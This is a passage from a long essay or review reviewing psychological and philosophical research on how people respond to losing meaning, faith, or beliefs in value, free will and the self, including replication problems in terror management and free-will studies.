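| Chronic distress | Rise and stay high, or were high already | 10.6% | 8.6–12.7% |
| Delayed onset | Become serious only after a long delay | 8.9% | 5.3–13.3% |

The shares add up to 106 percent because some studies did not find all four patterns, and each pattern's average includes only the studies that found it.

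In 2016, Frank Infurna and Suniya Luthar challenged the figure for resilience by reanalysing earlier data on people who had been widowed, divorced or made unemployed. When they changed the model's assumptions about how much people in the same group can differ from one another, fewer people counted as resilient. The Association for Psychological Science's *Natural Resilience to Major Life Stressors Not So Common* gives a rate of around 48 percent. Infurna told ASU News, in *Natural resilience to major life stressors not as common as thought*, that declines in wellbeing can last for several years.

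In *Resilience Is Common*, Galatzer-Levy and Bonanno (2016) replied that dozens of studies by independent researchers had found the same patterns using various models. They also objected that Infurna and Luthar had used different data and time points from the original studies, and a model that separated the patterns less clearly. The estimated share of resilient people is imprecise because it depends so much on the model's settings. But even at 48 percent, nearly half of those who suffer a major loss would have no prolonged crisis.

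Most of these studies measured symptoms of post-traumatic stress, which are a poor guide to motivation. A widower could sleep well and have no nightmares but see little point in anything he does. Losses that look severe from outside also matter more to some people than to others. The Association for Psychological Science describes a study in which Bonanno and colleagues followed 205 people who had been caring for a husband or wife, starting before the death. Some became less depressed after their spouse died, often because they hadn't liked the person they were looking after. These people did not lose an organizing value concept, so counting them as resilient doesn't help us understand what happens to people who do.

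### Growth that people report

Many people say that a trauma improved them. They report closer relationships, more confidence in coping or a greater appreciation of life. Psychologists call this post-traumatic growth. Some reported benefits are more modest, and Park gives the example of diabetic children who were glad to get snacks.

If these reports were accurate, rebuilding would be common. Researchers can check them only if they measured people before the event, as Patricia Frazier and colleagues did. Kaler, who was Frazier's doctoral student, reports that people's own accounts of how they had changed correlated only very weakly with their measured change.

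*Perceptions of Change after a Trauma and Perceived Posttraumatic Growth* (Boals, Bedford and Callahan, 2019) repeated the comparison with 64 students who suffered a trauma between the start and end of a semester. Scores on the standard growth questionnaire were not reliably related to measured growth. Poor memory doesn't seem to explain this, since a measure based on how the students remembered their earlier functioning did correlate with measured growth. The problem may be that asking people how a trauma has changed them encourages them to report improvement. With only 64 students, though, the study could have missed a modest relationship.

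Janoff-Bulman's theory suggests why people might overestimate their growth. If some good came of an assault, the victim can go on believing that the world is basically kind and fair. A victim who says that the assault changed her life for the better may be defending the beliefs she had before it. If so, psychologists who take her report at face value would conclude that she had rebuilt her beliefs when she had mostly kept them.

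Some growth is probably real, but suffering may not cause it. Mangelsdorf, Eid and Luhmann (2019) pooled 122 studies that followed 98,436 people through major life events. In the studies that began before the event, people's self-esteem, relationships and sense of mastery tended to improve after both bad and good events. None of these improvements amounts to a new purpose. Ruth might become more confident and closer to her sister without finding anything to replace the hopes she had for Daniel.

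### The wish to die sooner

Some terminally ill people want to die sooner. *Definition and validation of the nursing diagnosis label "wish to die"* reports estimates ranging from 1.5 to 37.8 percent of patients with advanced disease. The estimates vary so much because researchers asked different questions of different kinds of patient, and someone who sometimes hopes not to wake up may not be asking for a lethal drug. Even at the highest estimate, most patients don't have this wish. If a survival drive takes over when other aims fail, terminally ill people should want to live at least as much as before, even as they give up their plans. These figures fit the idea that the drive to survive usually lasts, but they don't show that it grows stronger.

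Rodin and colleagues studied 406 patients with metastatic bowel, stomach or lung cancer and similar conditions. *Resilience in Cancer Patients* summarises their results: depression and hopelessness each predicted the desire for a hastened death, independently of the other. The burden of the disease seemed to affect this desire by making patients depressed or hopeless. Patients with low spiritual wellbeing were more likely to be hopeless, as Frankl would have expected. But their spiritual wellbeing questionnaire covers peace and faith as well as meaning, so lost meaning may be only part of the explanation.

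Patients' own explanations are more varied. *A bioethical perspective on the meanings behind a wish to hasten death* lists physical discomfort, unbearable mental suffering, loss of dignity and independence, lack of support, tiredness of life and the feeling of being a burden. Some patients feared future pain. Others wanted control over how they died, or were trying to draw attention to their needs. *What a wish to die can mean* (Ohnsorge, Gudat and Rehmann-Sutter, 2014) draws on 116 interviews about 30 terminally ill cancer patients, and distinguishes patients' reasons for wanting to die from what the wish meant to them and what purpose it served.

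Many of these patients have not lost their motivation. A retired builder who wants to die so that his daughter can stop nursing him still cares about her, and that concern now outweighs his wish to live. If he has always tried not to be a burden, this is closer to persistence than to losing motivation. The supposed fallback drives can also conflict, because a patient who wants to die before the pain gets worse has to choose between comfort and survival.

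### Meaning without a future

The psychiatrist William Breitbart and his colleagues drew on Frankl's work to develop meaning-centred group psychotherapy for people with advanced cancer. *The Present State of Existential Interventions Within Palliative Care* describes the therapy as an eight-week programme of teaching, discussion and exercises. Patients consider what has given their lives meaning, how cancer has affected their sense of who they are, and what they will leave behind.

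Breitbart's team randomly assigned 90 patients with advanced cancer to either meaning-centred group therapy or a supportive group. Spiritual wellbeing improved significantly more in the meaning-centred groups. Both kinds of group provided company and a sympathetic therapist, so the extra benefit probably came from something else in the meaning-centred programme. This could have been its clear structure rather than the discussions of meaning.

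So a sense of meaning can probably improve even when survival is no longer possible. It is less certain that therapy can restore meaning someone has lost. The programme aims to sustain or enhance patients' sense of meaning, and patients did not need to have lost it to take part. Those who think everything is pointless may also be the least likely to sign up for eight weeks of discussion about meaning. *Long-term efficacy of meaning-centered group psychotherapy for cancer survivors* (Holtmaat, van der Spek and colleagues, 2020) followed up one trial after two years, but studies of cancer survivors can't show whether therapy restores lost meaning in people who are dying, because survivors can still make long-term plans.

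Breitbart's programme relies partly on sources of meaning that don't depend on having a future. A dying bus driver may find meaning in having brought up three children. His illness can't undo that, just as the end of the buffalo hunt could not undo the coups that Plenty Coups had counted. In Martela and Steger's terms, remembering this may restore his sense of significance without giving him a purpose. Deciding to record the family's stories for his grandchildren would give him one.

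## Experiments that threaten people's sense of meaning

Researchers can't take away people's faith or give them cancer, so social psychologists have tried to disturb people's sense of meaning slightly, for a few minutes at a time. They choose at random who thinks about death or does a dull puzzle. Random assignment avoids the selection problem in the studies of people who left a religion, but the threat in these experiments is much milder. If Frankl was right about pleasure, people should seek more of it when their sense of meaning is disturbed. Two well-known theories predict that they will turn to their values instead.

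### The meaning maintenance model

Heine, Proulx and Vohs (2006), in *The meaning maintenance model*, proposed that people need to see events as fitting the relations they have learned to expect. They count both the belief that hard work is rewarded and the expectation that hearts on playing cards are red as frameworks of meaning. When an event violates a framework, people can revise the framework or reinterpret the event, as in Park's model. Heine and colleagues added a third response, fluid compensation, in which people affirm a different and possibly unrelated framework. For example, a man who finds his watch running backwards might judge shoplifting a little more harshly.

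In *The Case of the Transmogrifying Experimenter*, Proulx and Heine tested whether an event that most people didn't notice could threaten their sense of meaning. They randomly assigned 81 psychology students to three groups. The control group answered questions about entertainment. While the second group answered the same questions, the woman running the session opened a filing cabinet and stepped back, and another woman in identical clothes shut it and took her place. The third group wrote about their own deaths. All the students then read an arrest report for a prostitute and set her bond, from $0 to $999, as if they were the judge. Proulx and Heine treated a higher bond as a stronger affirmation of the belief that people must obey the law.

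Two more studies used male experimenters. In the last one, every student drank iced tea with food colouring, believing it was a herbal extract, and then saw the switch. Half had read that the extract often caused mild anxiety.

| Study | Group | Average bond |
|---|---|---|
| First (81 students) | No switch | $333 |
| First | Switch | $473 |
| First | Wrote about death | $528 |
| Second (46 students) | No switch | $248 |
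| Second | Switch | $466 |
| Third (52 students) | Switch, drink supposedly without side effects | $460 |
| Third | Switch, drink supposedly causing anxiety | $320 |

In the first study, the switch and death groups together differed from the control group by 0.70 standard deviations, a large difference for a change as small as swapping the experimenter. Only about one in ten students noticed the switch in the first two studies, and Proulx and Heine excluded those students from the analysis. They concluded from the third study that the switch made students vaguely uneasy, and that students relieved the unease by affirming a moral rule unless they could blame the feeling on the drink.

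The design is clever, but uneasy students may simply become irritable and punish everyone more harshly. Asking students to set a reward for someone who had returned a lost wallet would have helped rule this out. The groups were also small, with at most about 27 people each.

Proulx and Heine report similar results from threats that come closer to a loss of meaning. In one study, people completed a rigged questionnaire suggesting that their lives were pointless. Threatened participants in these studies were harsher towards a lawbreaker or someone who had insulted their country. Of the five outcomes, this is closest to persistence, since people held more firmly to values they already had. If the model is right, Anna might become more patriotic after she stops believing in God.

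But she might equally become stricter about crime or more devoted to her family. Routledge and Vess (2012), in *More than meets the eye*, complained that researchers had done little to answer an earlier criticism that the model doesn't clearly explain why people prefer one meaning to another. Without such an explanation, the model can't predict what will motivate a particular person.

### Reminders of death

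Terror management theory attributes some of the same behaviour to the fear of death. According to the theory, people want to stay alive but know that they will die, and they cope by believing in a culture whose values give them a purpose beyond survival. Reminders of death should therefore make them defend their worldview more strongly. In this theory, the wish to survive is a powerful motive, but it strengthens people's commitment to their values instead of replacing those values. Someone who lost their worldview would also lose a defence against the fear of death, so they would have a strong reason to find a new worldview.

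According to the meaning maintenance model, death is only one of many things that can disturb people's expectations. Proulx and Heine tested this in their second study by asking students to complete word fragments such as "coff_ _", which can become "coffee" or "coffin". Students who had seen the switch produced no more death-related words than the others, so thoughts of death probably didn't explain their higher bonds. But both theories predict a higher bond after someone has written about death. Hart (2014) described several lines of research that each try to explain the same laboratory effects, so another positive result may do little to show which theory is right.

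It is also doubtful that reminders of death have this effect at all. In 1994, the psychologist Jeff Greenberg and his colleagues reported that Americans who wrote about their own deaths showed a stronger preference for the writer of a pro-American essay over the writer of an anti-American one. The Many Labs 4 project repeated this study in 21 American laboratories with more than 2,200 participants. To test whether expert advice helps a replication succeed, about half the laboratories, chosen at random, used a procedure developed with advice from several of the original researchers, and the rest designed their own.

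*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2022) did not find an effect of writing about death under any of its conditions. The analysis included 1,550 people from 17 laboratories. The overall difference between those who wrote about death and the control group was 0.07 standard deviations, with a plausible range of −0.03 to 0.17.

Some terror management researchers objected to the design of *Many Labs 4*. In an earlier account of the project, Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff (2019) acknowledged that at least one of the original researchers would not have run the study when it took place, between September 2016 and May 2017. Donald Trump was elected president during those months, and Americans may have reacted unusually to essays about their country. Three critics also objected to the analysis, according to *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science* (Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues).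 They argued that the project's published plan required at least 40 people in each group, and they found a significant effect when they left out laboratories that had fallen short.

Hoogeveen's team then analysed the data using 45 combinations of rules about whom to include. In 43 of them the evidence favoured no effect. The other two favoured an effect, but only by odds of 1.5 and 1.7 to 1, which is close to no evidence either way. Using the critics' rules, the team estimated effects of 0.08 to 0.18 standard deviations, none clearly different from zero. The strictest of these rules kept only 225 people. The critics may have been right about the plan, but their reading of it leaves too little data to show that the effect exists.

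Other attempts to replicate mortality salience effects have also failed. Sætrevik and Sjåstad tested 101 Norwegians in a laboratory and 784 Americans online in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023) reported another series of failures in *A set of failed replications of the mortality salience effects*.

One part of the theory has survived a large replication, but the effect was tiny. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, asked more than 3,400 students in 11 countries to write about either death or dental pain, then tested how easily death-related words came to mind. Given six word fragments that could be completed as death-related words, students who had written about death completed an average of 0.17 more of them that way. The study did not test whether writing about death made anyone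 defend a worldview. Rife and colleagues suggested that the usual writing exercise may be too weak to do so. A stronger reminder might work, but that would make it harder to explain the results of hundreds of earlier experiments that used weak ones.

In *Managing the Terror of Publication Bias* (2025), Chen, Benjamin and colleagues reviewed between 643 and 825 of these experiments, depending on the analysis. They concluded that some probably detected real effects, but that many individual results may be spurious. The average experiment had about 28 people in each group, compared with the 200 they recommended. They didn't dismiss the theory, even though one of them, Steven Heine, helped devise the rival meaning maintenance model.

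*R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a post on the blog Replication Index, was much harsher about the same literature. It estimated that 43 percent of the significant results could be false positives, meaning that they arose by chance, with a plausible range of 20 to 100 percent. The top of that range does not show that all the results are false, but more than 800 published successes should have been enough to rule that out.

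Chen and colleagues advised researchers to plan for an effect of r = .18, or roughly 0.37 standard deviations. This is more than twice the highest plausible value in Many Labs 4. Other versions of the experiment may have larger effects, but there is no good reason to expect a brief reminder of death to strengthen people's worldviews reliably. The switched-experimenter studies deserve similar caution because their groups were no larger than those in the average terror management experiment, and their main measure came from the same literature.

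### Boredom and eating

None of the experiments described so far offered people any pleasure, so they couldn't show whether people turn to pleasure when their sense of meaning is threatened. Research on boredom comes closer to testing this. *Eaten up by boredom* (Moynihan, van Tilburg and colleagues, 2015) describes boredom as a feeling that what one is doing has no purpose. Bored people notice the gap between what they are doing and the purposeful life they would like, and find it unpleasant. They can close the gap by doing something worthwhile. If they can't, they may try to stop thinking about themselves, and food with a strong taste or striking appearance can help by drawing their attention to their senses.

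To test this, 33 people in Limerick, Ireland, recorded their food and their boredom for a week. They ate about 100 extra calories for each standard deviation increase in boredom. This fits the theory, but it could also be explained by people eating from habit on quiet days at home. In a fuller analysis, people also ate more on days they enjoyed, so they evidently don't need to lack purpose to eat more. A standard deviation increase in boredom was associated with 124 extra calories, and the same increase in enjoyment with 136, each with the other held constant.

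In the next study, an experiment, 79 students did a puzzle in which they connected objects with lines that could not cross. In the more interesting version, they connected cows to troughs and chickens to coops. In the boring version, the objects were circles, rectangles, triangles and squares. The students then rated how much they felt like snacking, from 1 to 7. They had already filled in a questionnaire about how much attention they paid to their own feelings, because the theory predicts that self-aware people will want to escape boredom the most.

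Boredom had no reliable effect on the desire to snack among the students as a whole. Its effect depended on self-awareness, though this result was only just statistically significant. The regression figures imply that the boring puzzle raised the desire to snack by about 1.4 points in students one standard deviation above average in self-awareness, and lowered it by about half a point in those one standard deviation below. So the experiment supports the idea that some people seek escape through food, but not that people in general turn to pleasure.

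In the last study, 44 students watched a 15-minute film, either on how to set up a fish farm or on the abuse of dolphins, with bowls of ten sweets, ten cherry tomatoes and ten crackers in front of them. Self-aware students ate more sweets and more tomatoes than less self-aware ones during the fish-farming film, but not reliably more during the sad dolphin film. There was no such pattern for crackers. In a small pilot study, students had rated sweets and tomatoes as more "exciting" than crackers, which fits the idea that bored people want stimulation.

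This study had no neutral film, so we can't tell whether boredom made self-aware students eat more or the film about cruelty to dolphins made them eat less. The published figures for boredom's overall effect on eating sweets are identical to those for the desire to snack in the previous study, and they imply 79 participants instead of 44. This is presumably a copying error, so the overall effect on sweets is unclear.

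Moynihan and colleagues did not think that bored people were eating to feel better. They pointed out that boredom was still linked to eating in the diaries after they allowed for people's general negative mood. They also described eating as an active escape, and cited evidence that people can mostly still control themselves after a threat to meaning. Eating to escape differs from Frankl's will to pleasure, because a bored person who wants distraction might be just as satisfied with something unpleasant, such as a cold shower.

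A later survey is also evidence against a simple desire for pleasure as the explanation. In *Consumed by boredom*, van Tilburg, Pekrun and Igou asked 302 British adults how they chose food during the COVID-19 pandemic. Bored people cared more about convenience and less about health and ethics, but they were no more likely to choose food to regulate their mood. This looks a little like motivational loss, because some of their values mattered less and pleasure did not clearly replace them. But a survey can't show that boredom caused the difference. For example, people who lived alone with nothing to do may have been both more bored and less inclined to cook.

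### Escape or purpose

In other experiments, bored people looked for meaning. Moynihan and colleagues cite work by van Tilburg and Igou in which bored people valued their own groups more and other groups less. In another study, van Tilburg, Igou and Constantine Sedikides found that boredom made people nostalgic, apparently because nostalgia restored some sense of meaning. These responses resemble fluid compensation, since being bored by a puzzle gives a student no obvious reason to think better of their nation.

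The psychologist Arnaud Wisman, one of Moynihan's co-authors, suggested that people with a strong, coherent worldview can respond by defending it, while those with a weaker one, or who feel unable to live up to their culture's standards, are more likely to eat to escape self-awareness. If so, a confident churchgoer who is bored at work might think about her faith, while a colleague without strong beliefs might get a snack.

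The activities available to people may matter at least as much. PsyPost's *Finding meaning in food* quotes van Tilburg as saying that bored people are more eager to take up other activities that might give them a sense of purpose, which can have good or bad results. In these experiments, the researchers chose which activities to offer. Some students could eat sweets and others could praise their group in a questionnaire, so the results don't show which activity they would have preferred.

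A better experiment would offer both pleasant and meaningful activities. Researchers could bore half of their participants, then let everyone choose between eating sweets, playing a game and writing a letter for a charity they support. If boredom made people choose sweets or the game more often and the letter less often, mainly among those with weak worldviews, that would support both Wisman's suggestion and a limited form of fallback. If bored people mostly wrote letters, it would be hard to argue that pleasure takes over whenever purpose is missing.

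### From the laboratory to a lost worldview

A student bored by the fish farm usually knows what would be worth doing, and she is bored partly because she would rather be studying, seeing her friends or earning money. The next fifteen minutes seem pointless to her, but she still has everything that makes those other activities seem worthwhile. Anna's problem is different because God's will helped to determine which activities were worthwhile.

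This difference could make the experiments underestimate fallback. Students whose experimenter is switched still have their morality, country and personal plans, and can affirm any of these. Someone who loses a concept that organizes their values may lose several of these at once. On Wisman's account, that person should be especially likely to escape into food or other distractions. Yet Hui and colleagues found no special rise in hedonism among people who left Christianity, perhaps because they still had enough other values and relationships to rely on.

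Severe threats, unlike a dull film, may also reduce motivation. Moynihan and colleagues cite research in which people became temporarily numb to emotional pain after experiences that threatened their sense of meaning, such as social exclusion. People in this state may have little interest in eating sweets or expressing patriotism. The depressed patients described earlier wanted snacks slightly less than healthy people did, which is another reason not to assume that a greater loss of purpose leads to more eating.

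Proulx and Heine thought that people affirm unrelated beliefs mainly in the short term, and that in the long run they seek more lasting meaning by revising their beliefs or reinterpreting what happened. So even if the effect is real, a higher bond set minutes after a strange event is weak evidence of how someone will live a year after losing their faith.

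## People who stop believing in value, free will or the self

A student bored by a film about fish farming still thinks that other things are worth doing. Some people come to doubt that anything is worth doing. Others stop believing that they choose their own actions, or that they will still be the same person in ten years. Such beliefs seem to underlie almost everything people do. If ordinary motives depend on them, people who lose these beliefs should become less motivated.

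### Tolstoy and Mill

At about 50, the novelist Leo Tolstoy was rich and famous, had a wife and children he loved, and could keep up with the peasants at mowing. He also hid a rope from himself so that he wouldn't hang himself, and gave up shooting because a gun made suicide too easy. In *A Confession* (1879–80), he wrote that whenever he thought about running his estate or educating his son, he asked himself why, and had no answer. He went on eating and sleeping, but had no desire that he thought was reasonable to satisfy.

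Tolstoy believed that people of his class had four ways of dealing with the thought that life is pointless. Some never realized that it was. Others enjoyed whatever pleasures they had, which he called epicureanism. A few, whom he admired, killed themselves. The rest, among whom he counted himself, saw that life was pointless but clung to it out of weakness.

Tolstoy thought most of his circle had chosen pleasure, but he couldn't join them. He compared himself to a traveller in an old fable who hangs from a branch above a dragon and licks honey from the leaves while two mice gnaw through the branch. The honey stood for his family and his writing, the things he had enjoyed most. He no longer enjoyed them, so pleasure couldn't become his motive. He still had some wish to live, since he hid a rope from himself even though he had concluded that suicide was the rational course. But nothing in *A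 Confession* suggests that this wish grew stronger or gave him anything to do.

Tolstoy recovered by turning to working people, who thought that God had given them their lives and that they should live as God wanted. In *My Religion* (1884), he wrote that he then stopped wanting what he had wanted before, and that what had seemed good now seemed bad. He lost his motivation and then rebuilt it, although he also wrote in *A Confession* that the strength that returned to him was the same strength he had had in childhood.

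Losing his religion can't have been the whole cause of Tolstoy's crisis. By his own account he had lived without faith for 35 years, from the age of about 15, and he wrote *War and Peace* and *Anna Karenina* in that time. Depression is an obvious alternative explanation, and Bost (2017), in *One Man's Journey*, reads *A Confession* as a book about depression. Tolstoy said he could still do mental work for eight or ten hours at a stretch, which many depressed people could not, but his suicidal thoughts and loss of enjoyment fit the diagnosis well. He also wrote the book after converting, which gave him a reason to make his earlier life look empty.

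The English philosopher John Stuart Mill had wanted to reform the world since reading Jeremy Bentham at 15. Bentham judged laws and actions by how much happiness they produced. In his *Autobiography*, Mill recalled asking himself in the autumn of 1826 whether he would be happy if every reform he hoped for came about at once. He realised he would not, and felt he had nothing left to live for. He kept up his usual work out of habit and even gave speeches to a debating society that winter, though he later remembered almost nothing about them.

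After about six months, Mill read a passage in the memoirs of the French writer Jean-François Marmontel in which the young Marmontel, whose father has just died, resolves to take his place in the family. Mill wept, and was relieved to find that he could still feel something. He gradually began to enjoy books, conversation and sunshine again, though he had several relapses. He still believed that happiness was the purpose of life, but decided that people find it only by aiming at something else.

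During his crisis, Mill kept up his habits but lost his motivation. As part of his recovery, he changed his idea of how to reach happiness but kept it as his goal. Unlike Tolstoy, he still believed his aims were good but no longer cared about them, so depression explains his case better than lost belief does. Mill himself blamed his education, which had trained him to analyse his feelings until they wore away. His memoir is imperfect evidence for this, because he drafted it nearly thirty years later. Austin points out in *John Stuart Mill, the Autobiography, and the Paradox of Happiness* that Mill also cut emotional passages about his father when he revised it.

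### Kahane's argument

The philosopher R. M. Hare once had a young Swiss guest who read Albert Camus and despaired, convinced that nothing mattered. Hare asked him what "matters" means, and argued that to say something matters is to express concern about it. The guest admitted that he was concerned about many things, and Hare reported that this ended the crisis.

Kahane (2016), in *If Nothing Matters*, thinks this was too quick. Perhaps people who say that suffering matters mean that it deserves concern whether or not anyone is concerned about it. If so, and if nothing has this kind of value, then the guest was right. Kahane calls this view evaluative nihilism: nothing is good or bad, and nobody has a reason to do, want or feel anything. He doesn't argue that it is true. He asks what would happen to people who really believed it, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

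1. People would go on as before only if they kept roughly the same concerns after coming to believe in nihilism.
2. To believe in nihilism is to believe that every claim that something is good or bad is false.
3. So these people would lose their particular beliefs about value, such as the belief that suffering is bad. In the same way, someone who decides that there are no witches stops believing that a neighbour is a witch.
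4. What people care about mostly follows what they think is valuable. Someone who comes to see bird-watching as completely pointless will normally stop caring about it.
5. So people who came to believe in nihilism would probably stop caring about many of the things they now value, and would not go on as before.

Kahane's conclusion is a prediction rather than advice, because nihilism gives nobody a reason either to stop caring or to carry on. He thinks that hunger, the dislike of pain and the attraction to sensory pleasure would probably survive, because they don't depend on beliefs about value. People would probably lose their moral principles, long-term plans and deepest personal projects. This would be fallback by subtraction, in which the basic drives direct more of a person's behaviour without getting stronger. He also allows that people might lose interest even in passing pleasures,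 which would be motivational loss.

Some philosophers expect much less to change. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Action also needs a passion, such as a desire or an aversion, so changing someone's beliefs needn't remove what drives them. Hume also wrote that his own sceptical arguments made him gloomy until he had dinner, played backgammon and talked with friends. Afterwards, the arguments seemed cold and strained to him. Thomas Nagel argued in *The Absurd* (1971) that something more basic than reasons keeps people going, so they go on in the same way after they are convinced that their reasons have run out.

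In reply to Hume's view of motivation, Kahane suggests that people may have a general desire to pursue whatever is valuable. A woman with this desire might learn Greek because she thinks Greek literature is valuable, and lose interest if she stopped thinking so. Hume's evening of backgammon is also weak evidence, since he had been doubting his reasoning and his senses, not the value of ordinary activities like eating dinner. In reply to Nagel, Kahane argues that anyone who expects life to go on as before must hold that beliefs about value barely affect what people care about, which is hard to accept.

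But step 4 becomes doubtful when it covers everything at once. A man who decides that bird-watching is pointless gives it up partly because he has better things to do with his Sundays. A nihilist doesn't believe that anything is better, so he lacks this reason to stop. The belief that something is valuable may also be an effect of caring about it rather than the cause. A father probably thinks his daughter is valuable because he loves her, in which case his love could survive the loss of that belief.

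Some philosophers say they are nihilists. In *No Point of View Except Ours?*, Elson says that nothing matters and is quite upset about it. Kahane thinks such despair is confused, because if nothing matters, then it doesn't matter that nothing matters. Elson replies that many people hope for guidance that doesn't depend on what they happen to want, and that losing this hope can understandably upset them. Whoever is right, Elson still cares about things and still writes philosophy papers, which counts somewhat against step 5.

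Kahane replies to examples like this that people can sincerely assert a radical view without fully believing it. That makes the prediction hard to test, since anyone who carries on as before can be said not to have really believed in nihilism. He also replies that people who take the view so seriously that they stop functioning are unlikely to publish. This is a fair point about survivorship bias, which also affects the evidence on prophetic groups, since it comes from those that left good records.

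J. L. Mackie, who denied that there are objective values, thought that giving up belief in them could weaken people's concerns and sense of purpose "at least temporarily". If the effect is only temporary, people can recover their concerns without recovering the belief.

### After moral truth

Mackie is best known for a narrower view, moral error theory. According to this theory, moral claims are meant to describe objective facts about right and wrong, but there are no such facts, so the claims are false. An error theorist can still think that friendship or good health is worth having. Error theorists disagree about what people who accept the theory should do with moral language.

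Abolitionists such as the philosopher Richard Garner want people to stop using moral language. They argue that it makes disputes more bitter, and that sympathy and self-interest are enough to live by. Richard Joyce, in *The Myth of Morality* (2001), recommends keeping morality as a useful fiction. People often act against their own long-term interests when tempted, and the thought that stealing is simply wrong can stop them before they start weighing the risks. Jonas Olson, in *Moral Error Theory* (2014), recommends keeping ordinary moral beliefs in daily life and accepting error theory when doing philosophy.

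Suppose that an error theorist finds a wallet full of cash in an empty street.

| Recommendation | What the error theorist thinks | Why they return the wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish moral talk | The owner will be upset | Sympathy for the owner |
| Keep it as a fiction (Joyce) | Keeping the money would be wrong, as one might think within a story | A habit of thought they have chosen to keep up |
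| Carry on as before (Olson) | Keeping the money would be wrong | A moral belief they would reject in a seminar |

Joyce's proposal resembles reinterpretation, while Olson's resembles persistence. The abolitionist expects persistence too, in the form of sympathy, which never depended on moral truth.

It is doubtful whether a fiction can motivate people when it matters. A murder in a detective novel may horrify readers, but they don't phone the police. Joyce's best reply is that people adopt the fiction when they are calm and use it so often that they rarely question it.

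A different problem with Olson's proposal is that it seems to require people to believe something they think is false. Olson suggests that strong emotions would temporarily bring moral beliefs back. Kahane gives the example of an error theorist who sees hooligans set fire to a cat and can't help judging this to be wrong. He argues that the person has given up error theory for that moment, and may return to it once the memory fades. Alternating like this is less tidy than Olson's proposal but perhaps more realistic.

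A complete nihilist can't accept any of the three proposals, because they can't say that a fiction is useful or that bitter disputes are bad. The proposals are also recommendations, so they are weak evidence of what people actually do when they stop believing in moral truth.

### Experiments on free will

Psychologists have tried to change people's belief in free will by experiment. In *The Value of Believing in Free Will* (Vohs and Schooler, 2008), 30 undergraduates each read one of two passages from a book by the biologist Francis Crick. One passage claimed that free will is an illusion, and the other discussed consciousness without mentioning free will.

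The students then did 20 sums on a computer. The experimenter told them that a programming fault would make the answers appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar, and asked them to solve the problems honestly. Those who had read that free will is an illusion believed in it less and cheated more. *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?* (Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues) reports differences of 1.20 standard deviations for belief and 0.88 for cheating, which are very large for a few minutes' reading.

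Cheating in this task only meant failing to press a key, so a careless student could look dishonest. Vohs and Schooler made cheating more deliberate in a second experiment with 122 people. Some participants marked their own answers to 15 test questions and paid themselves a dollar for each correct one. Those who had first read statements in favour of determinism, the view that earlier causes fix everything people do, took more money than the others.

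Other psychologists struggled to repeat these results. Zwaan (2013) described one of the first failed attempts in a blog post. Embley, Johnson and Giner-Sorolla found no effect on cheating in 2015, but their text may have been hard to understand and their measure of belief was unreliable. Buttrick and colleagues (2020), in *Many Labs 5*, therefore tested 621 people, some with similar materials and others with a clearer text and a better questionnaire. The improvements made no difference. Overall, the text changed belief by 0.06 standard deviations and cheating by 0.08, and neither figure was reliably different from zero. Nadelhoffer and colleagues ran five more studies, the largest with 982 people, and were largely unsuccessful too.

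*Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022), which Schooler co-wrote, combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. The table gives the results in standard deviations. The last column shows them after correcting for the tendency of small studies to be published only when they find large effects, using two methods that sometimes produce different estimates.

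| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average effect of anti-free-will messages | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in free will | 119 | −0.29 | −0.31 to −0.33 |
| Belief in determinism | 53 | +0.17 | +0.06 to +0.13 |
| Antisocial behaviour and attitudes | 23 | +0.33 | 0 |
| Cheating | 8 | +0.39, possibly by chance | 0 |
| Conformity | 6 | +0.26, possibly by chance | 0 |
| Punishing others | 9 | −0.15, possibly by chance | 0 |

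The messages seem to change what people say they believe, but not by much. When the comparison group read something neutral instead of a defence of free will, the effect on belief in free will was −0.18. The effect was also weaker at the end of the session than straight after the reading. The messages reduced belief in a non-physical mind about as much as belief in free will, so even a clear change in behaviour would be hard to attribute to weaker belief in free will alone.

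The corrected figures for behaviour don't rule out an effect. Genschow and colleagues cite research in which interventions changed people's behaviour about half as much as their intentions. If beliefs work similarly, we might expect an effect on behaviour of about 0.15. Detecting that reliably would take about 700 people in each group, but the average group had fewer than 100. The corrections for cheating, conformity and punishment are also unreliable because they are based on few experiments.

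People who have always believed less in free will might behave differently from people who have just read an argument against it. In a 2023 study listed on FORRT's *Prosocial Benefits of Feeling Free*, people who believed more strongly in free will were more willing to help others, but belief in a non-physical mind was a better predictor of this willingness. Participants in *Many Labs 5* who believed less in free will were no more likely to cheat.

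These results fit persistence, since people's moral habits seem to continue when their belief in free will weakens. But a student who believes in free will slightly less for half an hour has not lost a worldview. Studying people who have rejected a basic belief about themselves for years would be a better test.

### Tibetan monastics who deny a lasting self

Buddhist philosophers teach that no self persists through a person's life. In their view, a person is a changing collection of traits and mental events, and people fear death because they mistakenly think they have a self to lose. The British philosopher Derek Parfit reached similar conclusions. If these philosophers are right, people who give up belief in a lasting self should fear death less and care more about others.

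In *Death and the Self*, Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) compared Buddhist monks and nuns from Tibetan monasteries in India with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Americans. They asked 520 people how similar they expected to be to their present selves in a week, a year and five years, on a scale from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). Across the three periods, Americans averaged 78.7 and monastics 6.1. Every monastic answered 0 for the five-year period, and 95 percent of monastics said that the absence of a lasting self helped them cope with the prospect of death.

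Nichols and colleagues gave a larger sample of 1,585 people a questionnaire on why dying within a year would be frightening. Four of its 31 items concern the destruction of the self. In another task, 1,181 people imagined having a disease that would kill them in six months. They could take a medicine that would give them six more months, or let it go to a stranger with the same disease. The researchers varied how much time the stranger would gain, from a month or less to more than five years.

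| Group | Belief in a lasting core self (1–7) | Fear of losing the self (1–7) | Would never give up the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72% |
| Lay Tibetans | 3.11 | 3.04 | Not tested |
| Bhutanese Buddhists | 2.99 | 3.63 | Not tested |
| Hindus | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34% |
| Christian Americans | 5.45 (all Americans) | 3.11 | 26% |
| Nonreligious Americans | 5.45 (all Americans) | 3.33 | 31% |

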